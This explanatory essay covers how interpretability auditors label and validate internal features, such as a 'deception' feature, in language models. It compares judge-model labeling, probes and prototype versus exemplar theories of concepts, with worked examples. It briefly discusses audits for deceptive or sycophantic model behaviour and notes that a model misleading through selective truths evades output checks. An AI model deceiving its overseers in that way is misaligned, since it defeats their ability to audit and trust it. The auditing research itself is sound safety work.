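# Whose notion of similarity should define a concept when auditing the inside of an AI model

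## What it means to check a feature against a concept

Interpretability is the practice of explaining what an AI system does in terms that people can understand, and mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the system's internal workings. Safety auditors are interested in it because a model's answers may not show its goals or plans. An auditor might report that one part of a language model "represents deception". This is shorthand for saying that a set of texts makes that part respond, and that the auditor judges those texts to be cases of the same thing.

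Deciding which things belong together requires a standard of similarity, and the auditor's is only one of those available. The model being audited may group things that a person would keep apart. In current practice, another AI model often does the sorting, because a large model has far more parts than people could inspect. Whether a part of the audited model should be labeled "deception" can therefore depend on whose standard is used.

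### Activations, features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations, which might contain ten thousand numbers in a large model. A single position in the list, called a neuron, is usually hard to interpret because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The same neuron might respond to recipes and to legal notices. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that respond to some inputs and not to others. For example, one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it.

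A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept they have chosen in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) uses "cat" as the example. Someone must first sort pictures by whether they show a cat. Researchers then train the classifier to distinguish the activations that the two groups produce. If it does very well, the network appears to encode information about cats.

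A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such sorting. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at any moment, so a word in a sentence about San Francisco might be represented by a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature and about 99 others. The autoencoder only numbers its features, so a person or a program has to work out afterward what each one responds to and name it.

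### The usual way to label a feature and test the label

Nobody can read through 34 million features by hand, so researchers give most of the naming to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Run the audited model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. They used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus.

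2. Show a second model, the explainer, some passages that activate one feature, with the activating words marked, and ask what they have in common. Their explainer received 40 passages of 32 tokens each and replied with a short label.

3. Give the label to a scorer model together with new passages, and ask which of them activate the feature. In their comparisons the scorer saw 100 that did and 100 that did not.

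In one illustration, a feature is active on "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer labels it, roughly, as words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. One of the new passages concerns the term "regression". Whether that counts as going back depends on which kind of similarity matters, because the word's root means going back, but statisticians use it for fitting a line to data.

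The third step has several versions. Detection tests whole passages, fuzzing tests whether the right words are marked, and simulation predicts a strength at every token. All three make much the same comparison. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 existing methods into one framework, in which every method compares how strongly the unit responds to each input with whether the concept is present in that input.

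Their toy case has six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the first three. In their usage, recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

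| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is much too broad but still has perfect recall. An auditor who checks only whether a label fits the most strongly activating inputs is measuring only recall, and so would miss this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues call this check perhaps the most common in use.

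All these scores compare the extension of a concept, which is the set of things it applies to, with the extension of a feature, which is the set of inputs that activate it. A definition gives a condition for membership, which also covers cases nobody has seen yet. "Pet" and "dog or cat" have different definitions, but they have the same extension on these six images, so every measure in the table would give them the same score. A photograph of a goldfish would separate them, but only if whoever picks the images includes one.

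### Where similarity enters

So the procedure requires a judgment of similarity both when the explainer says what the activating passages share and when someone decides what counts as a fair set of new passages.

Any handful of passages has many things in common, and which ones stand out depends on the passages chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations writes concise, specific labels that fit those passages but miss much of the weaker activity. When the passages come from the whole range of activation strengths, the labels cover more but can become too broad to mean much. Neither label is simply wrong, because the first describes the feature's clearest cases and the second tries to describe everything that activates it.

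Deciding what counts as "new inputs of the same kind" involves a similar choice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes new data that researchers could just as well have collected the first time from data they seek out to refute the explanation. More dogs and cats would be the first sort, and the goldfish is the second. A label can fit any amount of the first sort and still fail immediately on the second.

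Even the more modest kind of test can give unreliable scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two fairly small language models that varied one part of the procedure at a time and measured how well individual features kept their scores, from near 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (perfectly). For detection, the most reliable of the tests, the results were 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models when only the wording of the label changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when only the random draw of activating passages changed. Changing the corpus also reshuffled the scores. Some of that may reflect real differences, since a feature can specialise in one kind of text, but the reshuffling also appeared between two collections of general web text. None of this is evidence of rival standards of similarity, because a random draw involves nobody's judgment. But it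 does mean that a label's score depends on the sample as well as the feature, so an auditor's choice of sample affects the score.

The inactive passages matter just as much. If the label is "deception" and the scorer has to tell lies from recipes, almost any label related to dishonesty would pass. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder inactive passages to the random ones. In these, the feature under test is inactive, but another feature with a similar direction in the audited model's activations is active.

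### Three parties who might judge

People are the obvious candidates to define a concept. They can rate labels against passages, pick the intruder from a set of activating texts, or annotate the data beforehand. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) took the last approach with vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They define interpretability as the degree to which features line up with concepts that people understand, and they measure it using human annotations, such as a striped belly on a bird. They then check each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in only one attribute. They point out that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to learn the groupings that human observers find meaningful. Under their definition, a feature that tracks something the annotators never recorded gets no credit for it, however much the model uses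 it.

The audited model can also supply the standard of similarity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses closeness in the model's own activations, rather than a person's judgment, to determine which of its harder negatives resemble the real cases. Some researchers go further and have the audited model describe its own activations in words.

Most often, though, the standard comes from a judge model, a separate AI model that labels or scores features in place of a person. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, writes each description and then uses it to predict how strongly new documents activate the feature. If that model groups texts in a peculiar way, the peculiarity affects both the description and the test, and the score may well be high. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*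 instead uses two judges, a Qwen model and a Mistral model, which test each other's descriptions. This guards against the quirks of either model, but not against quirks they share.

Some prompts explicitly rely on the judge's own sense of similarity by leaving it to decide what counts as unrelated. The prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs the judge to compare the meaning or function of the marked words across examples, and to reject features that mix unrelated meanings or functions even where the surrounding contexts look similar.

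Paulo and colleagues compared a judge model with people by having human raters score the labels of 81 features. The rank correlation with the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. That is respectable agreement on average, but it still allows plenty of disagreement about any one feature, and an audit for deception may depend on one feature.

The interpreter is not always separate from the model being studied. Chalmers reports that just under half of the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet study seemed interpretable, and adds that the result is somewhat complicated because Claude itself did the interpreting.

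### Features and concepts

Even if a label passes every test, it doesn't follow that the model has the concept. Chalmers's example is a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept, and the same may be true of a model. The feature seems to mark a disposition or a trait. Other features may correspond to whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or to attitudes such as uncertainty. Chalmers suggests calling all of these "features" and leaving open which of them are concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a better candidate for a concept, partly because the model talks about the bridge obsessively when researchers amplify the feature. But other bridges can also activate it, so its extension doesn't quite match that of its name.

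For deception the difference has practical weight. A feature might be active when the model deceives someone, when it processes a news report about fraud, or when it writes dialogue for a swindler. Anthropic met this problem in an audit that it describes in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company identified features for a list of concepts that included deception, and flagged training transcripts on which such a feature was unusually active, in the top one per cent relative to a reference set. A pipeline that ran on Claude then sorted the transcripts into clusters. Clusters where the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, were "uninteresting" and dropped out, and people reviewed the most concerning of the rest. (In a later audit, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for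 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Claude also did the investigating, with a tool that turns activations into text.)

Excluding the fictional examples is sensible if the aim is to catch misconduct, but it is also a decision about what counts as similar. The feature was strongly active on both the swindler's dialogue and real swindling, yet the pipeline classed them as different in kind.

### Six texts and four attributes

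We can work through such rulings by hand with a small invented example. It uses four yes-or-no attributes of a statement: it is false, the speaker knows that it misleads, the speaker means it to be believed, and the hearer has not agreed to be misled. (Psychologists often call such properties features too, but "attribute" distinguishes them from the features inside a model.) Each text gets a four-digit code, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order.

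| Text | False | Speaker knows it misleads | Meant to be believed | Hearer has not agreed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | deception |
| Misleading truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | deception |
| Honest true report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not deception |
| Honest mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not deception |
| Actor's line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not deception |
| Poker bluff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | disputed |

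The lie might be a car seller's claim that the brakes are new, when the seller knows they are not. In the misleading truth, the seller says that the car passed its last inspection and keeps quiet about the brakes, which have since failed. In the honest mistake, the seller says the brakes are new and believes it, because a garage charged for replacing them but never did the work. An actor playing the seller on stage says the same words and knows they would mislead anyone who took them at face value, but the audience isn't supposed to take them that way. A poker player who bluffs with a weak hand by saying "I have the ace" does want the others to believe it, but they accepted when they sat down that players say such things.

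The coding is illustrative and does not come from a study. Real texts differ in far more than four ways. Most people would presumably accept the verdicts on the first five.

Two definitions fit all five of those verdicts. The first defines deception as a statement that the speaker knows is misleading and intends the hearer to believe. The second adds that the hearer has not agreed to be misled. Both count the lie and the misleading truth as deception, and exclude the honest report, the honest mistake and the actor's line. They differ on the bluff, which is deception only under the first definition.

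A feature might be active on the lie, the misleading truth and the bluff, and inactive on the other texts. Under the first definition, it matches the label "deception" perfectly, with an IoU of 3/3. Under the second, the bluff is a false alarm and the IoU is 2/3. If two auditors who held different definitions tested only the five agreed texts, they would both find a perfect match and wouldn't notice their disagreement. With a probe, the same problem arises earlier, during training. A probe trained on the five agreed texts will still return an answer for the bluff, but those five labels don't determine whether that answer is right.

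## Concepts as prototypes

Two definitions of deception fit the five agreed texts but classify the poker bluff differently. We can classify the bluff without a definition by comparing it with prototypes. A prototype summarizes a category's typical member, and a new case goes into the category whose prototype it most resembles. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed this account in the 1970s to oppose a much older view, that a list of conditions defines a category and everything that meets them is a full and equal member.

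### Rosch's experiments

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked students to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category, using ten categories such as fruit, birds and furniture, with 50 to 60 items in each. The scale had seven points, with 1 meaning a very good example. The instructions explained that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, and that this has nothing to do with which dog a person would rather own.

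The 209 students agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly in half, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Uyeda and Mandler's ratings for 840 words, in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, correlated highly with Rosch's. Typicality also affects how people process what they see. In an earlier study, Rosch gave people the name of a color shortly before they judged whether two patches were the same. For matching pairs, hearing "red" sped up responses to good reds and slowed responses to poor ones, which suggests that the name brings to mind something close to the best example.

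Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes an item typical of its category. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had suggested that the things a word applies to may be related like members of a family, with many overlapping likenesses but nothing common to all. To test this, Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students list attributes, allowing a minute and a half per item. They scored each attribute from 1 to 20 by counting the items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores, so a chair would score highly if many other pieces of furniture shared its attributes.

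The rank correlation between this sum and rated typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four categories had only one attribute common to all 20 members, and two had none. The attribute common to all the fruits was "you eat it", which doesn't distinguish fruit from other foods such as bread.

Rosch and Mervis then counted the attributes that the five most typical items in each category all shared, and did the same for the five least typical.

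| Category | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

They think this explains the common illusion that all members of a category have a lot in common. People feel sure of this, even when they can't name an attribute that every member has, because they are thinking of the best examples.

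Typicality is different from membership. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is still entirely a bird. In some categories, though, the membership of borderline items is also uncertain. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 students to make 540 yes-or-no decisions about membership, and to repeat them all in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

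### A rule for the bluff

Rosch did not propose a procedure for deciding membership. Rosch and Mervis present family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, and a later essay by Rosch repeats that the principles aren't a model of how people process categories. One way to turn the idea into arithmetic is:

1. Average the known members of each category, attribute by attribute.
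2. Measure the distance *d* from the new case to each average by adding up the differences on all the attributes.
3. Convert each distance into a similarity, exp(−*d*), which is 1 when the distance is zero and falls toward 0 as the distance grows.
4. Divide the similarity to one category by the sum of the similarities to all categories. The result is the probability of putting the case in that category.

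Each text's code lists the four attributes in order: false, known to mislead, meant to be believed, hearer has not agreed. The two deceptive texts average (0.5, 1, 1, 1), and the three non-deceptive texts average (0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The bluff's code is (1, 1, 1, 0). Its distance from the deceptive average is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, and its distance from the non-deceptive average is 0.33 + 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 2.0. The similarities are therefore about 0.223 and 0.135, and the probability of "deception" is 0.223 / (0.223 + 0.135), or about 0.62.

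So the rule classifies the bluff as deception by a small margin. We can check the rule on the other five texts, where the verdicts are not in dispute.

| Text | Distance to deception average | Distance to other average | Probability of "deception" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading truth | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| Outright lie | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.76 |
| Poker bluff | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Honest true report | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
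| Honest mistake | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.46 |
| Actor's line | 2.5 | 2.33 | 0.46 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule wrongly classes the honest true report as deception, because the actor's line is so unlike the two honest statements that it pulls their shared average away from both. Changing the weights of the attributes doesn't help, since any weights that correct this error misclassify the actor's line. Raising the cutoff to anywhere between 0.54 and 0.76 gets all five texts right. But the bluff scores 0.62, so an auditor who chose 0.6 would call it deception and one who chose 0.7 would not, and there is no basis in the agreed texts for deciding which of them is right.

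The order at the top of the table is also odd, because the misleading truth scores higher than the outright lie, which most people would presumably call the clearer case of deception. Two of the three non-deceptive texts are false, so in this small sample being false counts slightly against being deceptive.

There is some evidence that people rely on averages, at least at first. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, had 32 students learn to sort 14 nonsense words into two groups, and compared each student's answers with the predictions of two models. Their prototype model, which was simpler than the rule above, added up the weights of the attributes that matched the prototype. The other model compared each word with every remembered member, using the distance, exponential and division steps listed here. Over the first 168 trials, the prototype model fitted better, even for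 students whose groups each contained an exception that looked more like the opposite prototype. In a second experiment, with 560 trials, the model based on remembered members fitted better by the end. These students saw the same few words dozens of times, which made individual words unusually easy to memorize.

### Validation habits that assume a prototype

An auditor who names a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most treats those inputs as the category's best examples. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoders for vision models, states the reasoning: if a concept keeps appearing among the images that activate a feature most, the feature is strongly associated with that concept.

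Even if the strongest activations are the most typical members, a label based on them could still be wrong. In the vehicle counts, the five most typical members were car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train. An explainer that saw only these might reasonably write "motorized transport on wheels", which would exclude the boat, the sled and the horse, all of which the students had listed. Paulo and colleagues saw the same problem with labels for language-model features. For an audit, the less typical examples may be the ones that matter. A model that misleads by choosing which true things to mention is harder to catch from its answers than one that tells flat lies, which are fairly easy to spot.

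A strong activation does not necessarily indicate a typical member of a category. In most autoencoders, a feature's activation measures how far the model's internal state extends in the feature's direction. The strongest activation therefore comes from the member furthest out in that direction, while a typical member is near the middle of the category. That furthest member could be a caricature, such as a passage that repeats the word "lie" in every sentence.

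The same difference appears in one of the simplest kinds of probe. Researchers average the activations for each of two classes, subtract one average from the other, and score new inputs by how far they lie along the resulting direction. For the attribute codes, this direction is (−0.17, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33), and a text's score is the sum of these numbers over the attributes it has. The misleading truth scores 1.33 and the outright lie 1.17. The prototype, which is the average of the two, scores 1.25, so the highest-scoring text is more extreme than the prototype.

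The natural cutoff is 0.90, halfway between the two class averages. With it, the probe classifies all five agreed texts correctly. The bluff scores 0.83, so the probe classifies it as not deceptive. The rule in the previous section used the same two averages but classified the bluff as deceptive, because it adds up the differences, whereas the probe in effect uses straight-line distance, which squares them first. Squaring gives extra weight to a single large mismatch, and the bluff has one because the poker players have agreed to be misled. The probe's better record on the agreed texts is some reason to prefer it, but five texts are a small sample.

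The verdict also depends on which texts the researchers include as examples of non-deception. If they leave out the actor's line, the direction becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the probe tests only whether the speaker knows the statement misleads. It then classes both the bluff and the actor's line as deception. "Everything that is not deception" has no typical member, so its average mostly reflects which examples the researchers happened to collect.

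### Typicality in language models

If people and models agreed about which members of a concept are typical, it would matter less whose prototype an auditor used. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2026), Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with human data from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 ratings and McCloskey and Glucksberg's membership study. They represented each word by its embedding, the list of numbers that a model computes for it. They took embeddings both from the input layer, before the model has used any context, and from deeper layers while the model processed a short sentence such as "This is a robin."

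They first tested whether models form the same broad groups as people. They sorted each model's embeddings into clusters using k-means, a standard procedure that places each word in the cluster with the nearest average. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The models scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Each of these figures comes from the layer that best matched the human categories, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. At the input layer, BERT-large scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B scored close to zero.

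The second test concerned typicality within a category. If a model's embeddings reflected human typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues measured closeness by the angle between embeddings and correlated it with the human ratings. These are some of the rank correlations for Rosch's 1975 data:

| Model | Input layer | Layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|
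| Word2Vec (word embeddings from 2013) | 0.35 | 0.35 (has only one layer) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (text half of an image-and-text model) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |

For most of the modern text generators, the correlation stayed below 0.2. In general, the layers that best separated the categories preserved less of the typicality within them, and the correlations remained weak when the researchers translated the words into four other languages. It is unclear whether each item was compared with the category's name, as the main text says, or with the center of its cluster, as the captions of the detailed tables say. Only the second is a distance to a prototype in Rosch's sense. A model might place "penguin" far from the average bird but close to the word "bird", since the two words often occur together.

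A third analysis scored how efficiently a set of categories summarizes its members. The score adds the information a category label gives about which item is meant to the spread of the members around their average, and a lower total means a more efficient set. Giving every word its own category reduces the spread to zero but makes the information as high as possible, and a single huge category does the reverse. The models' clusters scored as more efficient than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail that helps them reason flexibly. This result is partly built into the method, because k-means chooses clusters that keep the spread small, and human categories did not arise that way.

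Shani and colleagues found no significant link between efficiency and scores on a general knowledge test across 13 models (a correlation of −0.20). But Conklin et al. (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, report that how close a model's compression comes to optimal predicts its performance on a wide range of benchmarks. The two studies measured different things, since Shani and colleagues scored clusters of everyday nouns and Conklin et al. scored the model's compression as a whole. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, found that language models can develop human-like categories through the same efficiency principle that seems to shape human ones, although some leading models ended up with simpler systems.

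How researchers extract a representation also makes a large difference. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3 70B some examples of the task, then gave it a definition and had it supply the word. They used the model's activations at that point to represent the concept. Similarities between these representations had a rank correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word embeddings. Rating similarity is a different task from rating typicality, so this result doesn't contradict the low figures above. But it suggests that an embedding taken from a bare sentence may understate how much human-like structure the model contains.

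Tests of model outputs also give mixed results. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested, in Italian, whether models favor the more typical members of a category, such as a tumbler, which people think of as a type of glass before they think of a shot glass. The models could often pick the more typical item, but did so less reliably for categories in which people had named many kinds. When researchers had GPT-4 judge how typical book descriptions were of their genres, its judgments matched human ratings at least as well as the best previous method. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that typicality effects are much stronger in models trained on both images and text. CLIP's scores at the input layer fit with that, but its low scores at the deeper layer do not.

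These two kinds of evidence apply to different parts of an audit. Results like GPT-4's are relevant to a judge model because it gives its verdicts in words. Features and probes come from activations, where agreement with human typicality looks much weaker.

### Autoencoders built on prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues (2025) build prototypes into the autoencoder itself. In *Projecting Assumptions*, they argue that every autoencoder design assumes a certain shape for concepts and tends to miss concepts with a different shape. The standard design activates a feature when the model's internal state is far enough along a direction, so it treats a concept as everything on one side of a flat boundary. Their alternative, SpaDE, stores a set of prototypes, measures the distance from the internal state to each one, and activates only the features whose prototypes are nearest. A strong activation in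 SpaDE therefore means closeness to a prototype, which makes reading the strongest examples a more defensible way to find the typical ones.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn noticeably different features, which makes it hard to claim that either has found the model's own concepts. The method requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or in a relaxed version to stay close to one. This makes the features more consistent across training runs. The name comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that describes each data point as a mixture of a few extreme cases. An archetype in this sense is almost the opposite of a prototype, because it lies at a corner of the data rather than in the middle.

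*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025), a study of the vision model DINOv2, proposes that the model represents each patch of an image as a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own set of archetypes. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colors and "fluffy" among the textures. The paper connects this with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region in a space of meaningful dimensions such as hue or size, with typical members near its center. If the proposal is right, a direction is a poor description of a concept, because moving far enough along it leads out of the region. So far this is a hypothesis about one vision model, and nobody has shown that "deception" occupies a region of this kind in a language model.

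All three methods measure closeness in the audited model's own activations. Given the weak typicality correlations in language models, the inputs nearest to a learned prototype may not be the ones people would choose as the best examples. An auditor could check this by having people rate those inputs for typicality, as Rosch's students rated furniture.

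## Concepts as remembered examples

The prototype rule misjudged the honest true report because the actor's line distorted the average of the non-deceptive texts. Exemplar accounts avoid this problem by keeping each remembered member of a category, called an exemplar, separate. A new case goes into the category whose exemplars it resembles most in total. Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* that a new case reminds people of similar cases, and that people judge membership from these memories alone, without needing a summary of the category.

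### The context model and its generalization

Medin and Schaffer's context model compares two items one attribute at a time. A match contributes a factor of 1, a mismatch contributes a factor between 0 and 1, and the similarity is the product of these factors. If every mismatch has a factor of 0.4, items with one mismatch have a similarity of 0.4, and items with three have a similarity of 0.064. A single mismatch with a factor near zero makes two items dissimilar, however well they match otherwise.

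The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended this to attributes that vary by degree, such as size. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, give the formulas of the resulting generalized context model. For two categories, A and B, it works like this:

1. Measure the distance from the new case *x* to each remembered case *y*: *d*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *y*₂| + …, with one term for each attribute. The weight *w* is the attention a person gives to that attribute.
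2. Convert each distance into a similarity: *s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)). The sensitivity *c* sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.
3. Add up the similarities to all remembered members of A, and do the same for B. The probability of choosing A is A's sum divided by the total of both sums.

Since exp(−(*a* + *b*)) equals exp(−*a*) × exp(−*b*), the first two steps reproduce the context model's multiplication. (For attributes that people can't easily attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a color, the model uses straight-line distance instead.)

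The exponential gives near neighbors extra influence. With *c* = 1, two remembered cases at distances 1 and 3 contribute 0.37 + 0.05 = 0.42. Two cases at distance 2 contribute only 0.27, although the average distance is the same.

### The bluff among remembered texts

We can now classify the poker bluff by comparing it with each of the five agreed texts, setting every weight and the sensitivity to 1.

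| Remembered text | Verdict | Where the bluff differs | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | deception | hearer's agreement | 1 | 0.368 |
| Misleading truth | deception | falsity, hearer's agreement | 2 | 0.135 |
| Honest true report | not deception | falsity, speaker's knowledge, hearer's agreement | 3 | 0.050 |
| Honest mistake | not deception | speaker's knowledge, hearer's agreement | 2 | 0.135 |
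| Actor's line | not deception | meant to be believed | 1 | 0.368 |

The similarities to the deceptions add up to 0.503 and the similarities to the other texts to 0.553. The probability of "deception" is therefore 0.503 / 1.056, or about 0.48. The prototype rule gave 0.62, so the classification changes from "deception" to "not deception".

The change has two causes. The actor's line, which the average had diluted, now counts as a close neighbor. More importantly here, there are three non-deceptive texts and only two deceptive ones, and a sum favors the larger group. If we use the average similarity to each group instead of the sum, the probability of "deception" is 0.58. Repeating a type of example also favors its group. With a second outright lie in memory the probability rises to 0.61, and with a second actor's line instead it falls to 0.35. An auditor whose examples came from a collection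 of plays would therefore be less likely to call a bluff deceptive, without having made any decision about bluffs.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the exemplar rule classifies all five agreed texts correctly, which the prototype rule did not. But it does so partly by comparing each text with itself, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it will work on new texts. If we remove each text from memory before testing it, the exemplar rule gets all five wrong, while the prototype rule gets three wrong.

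### Changing the attention weights

The calculation gave every attribute the same weight, although falsity does little to separate deception from the rest. Exemplar theorists assume that people learn to attend to the attributes useful for the task. Here are two ways to ignore falsity and double the weight of another attribute, keeping the total weight at 4.

| Weights (false, speaker knows, meant to be believed, hearer has not agreed) | Bluff: probability of "deception" | Agreed texts correct when removed from memory |
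|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.48 | 0 of 5 |
| 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0.61 | 4 of 5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.37 | 4 of 5 |

Ignoring falsity makes the outright lie identical to the misleading truth, and the two honest statements identical to each other. This removes every error except the actor's line, which resembles nothing else in memory. But the two new sets of weights do equally well on the agreed texts and give different answers about the bluff. Someone who cares most about what the speaker knows will call it deception, while someone who cares most about the hearer's consent will not. The examples don't show which weights are right, so the choice needs some other justification.

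### Experiments with artificial categories

People often classify a category's prototype very well even though they have never seen it. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, showed that an exemplar model predicts this without assuming that people have formed a prototype. In one experiment that he reanalyzed, people learned which of two clubs individuals belonged to from their age, education and marital status. They classified each club's typical member more confidently than anything else, although it never appeared in training, but they were surer of having seen certain descriptions that had appeared often. An exemplar model with one adjustable number reproduced both orderings, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition. The model strongly favors a prototype in classification because it sums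 similarity to the remembered examples, and a prototype is close to many members of its own category and far from those of the other.

To tell the accounts apart, researchers needed categories for which they make different predictions. Medin and Schaffer's "5-4" design is the classic case. Its nine training items have four attributes, each with the value 1 or 2:

- Category A: 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121, 2111
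- Category B: 1122, 2112, 2221, 2222

Category A's prototype is 1111, which people don't see in training. The item 1112 differs from the prototype in one attribute and 1212 differs in two, so a prototype account predicts that 1112 will be easier to learn. But 1112 is one attribute away from only one other member of A and from two members of B, whereas 1212 is one attribute away from two other members of A and none of B. An exemplar account therefore tends to predict that 1212 will be easier.

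Nosofsky and colleagues ran this design with 40 students, using triangles and squares that varied in size and in the lines that filled them. The students learned 1212 better than 1112 throughout. In tests after each block of training, they put 1212 in category A 92% of the time, 1112 84% of the time and the unseen prototype 83% of the time. An exemplar model fitted the test results much better than a prototype model with the same number of adjustable parameters. Its total squared error was 0.35, compared with 1.58 for the prototype model.

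Researchers dispute how far this generalizes. The students saw each of the nine items 28 times during training, which makes memorization easy, and in Smith and Minda's experiments a prototype model fitted better early in training. But in the 5-4 experiment, item 1212 already had the advantage in the first block, when a prototype strategy should have been strongest.

Exemplar models are also flexible. When the sensitivity *c* is low, near neighbors lose their extra influence, and the model behaves much like a prototype model. The exemplar model that fitted the 5-4 results well allowed different items to become less similar with practice, which is equivalent to increasing *c*. It can therefore fit prototype-like behavior early on and exemplar-like behavior later. Nosofsky and colleagues acknowledge that exemplar models could also have explained the opposite result for the prototype, so only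 some findings count strongly against these models.

### Rocks and photographs

Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, compared the two kinds of model on real categories. They taught people with little or no experience of geology to sort photographs of igneous rocks into ten types, such as granite and pumice, using nine training photographs of each. They then tested the participants on the training photographs, on ordinary new ones, and on near-copies of the training photographs, made by rotating a picture, trimming its outline and changing its brightness. The 58 people who completed the study took one test immediately and another a week later.

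On average, the three kinds of test photograph were about equally far from the category prototypes, so a pure prototype account predicts similar accuracy on all of them. But in both tests, people did best on the old photographs, next best on the near-copies and worst on the ordinary new ones. People might have remembered the old photographs by rote and relied on a prototype for everything else, but that wouldn't explain why they did better on the near-copies than on the ordinary new photographs, since they had seen neither before.

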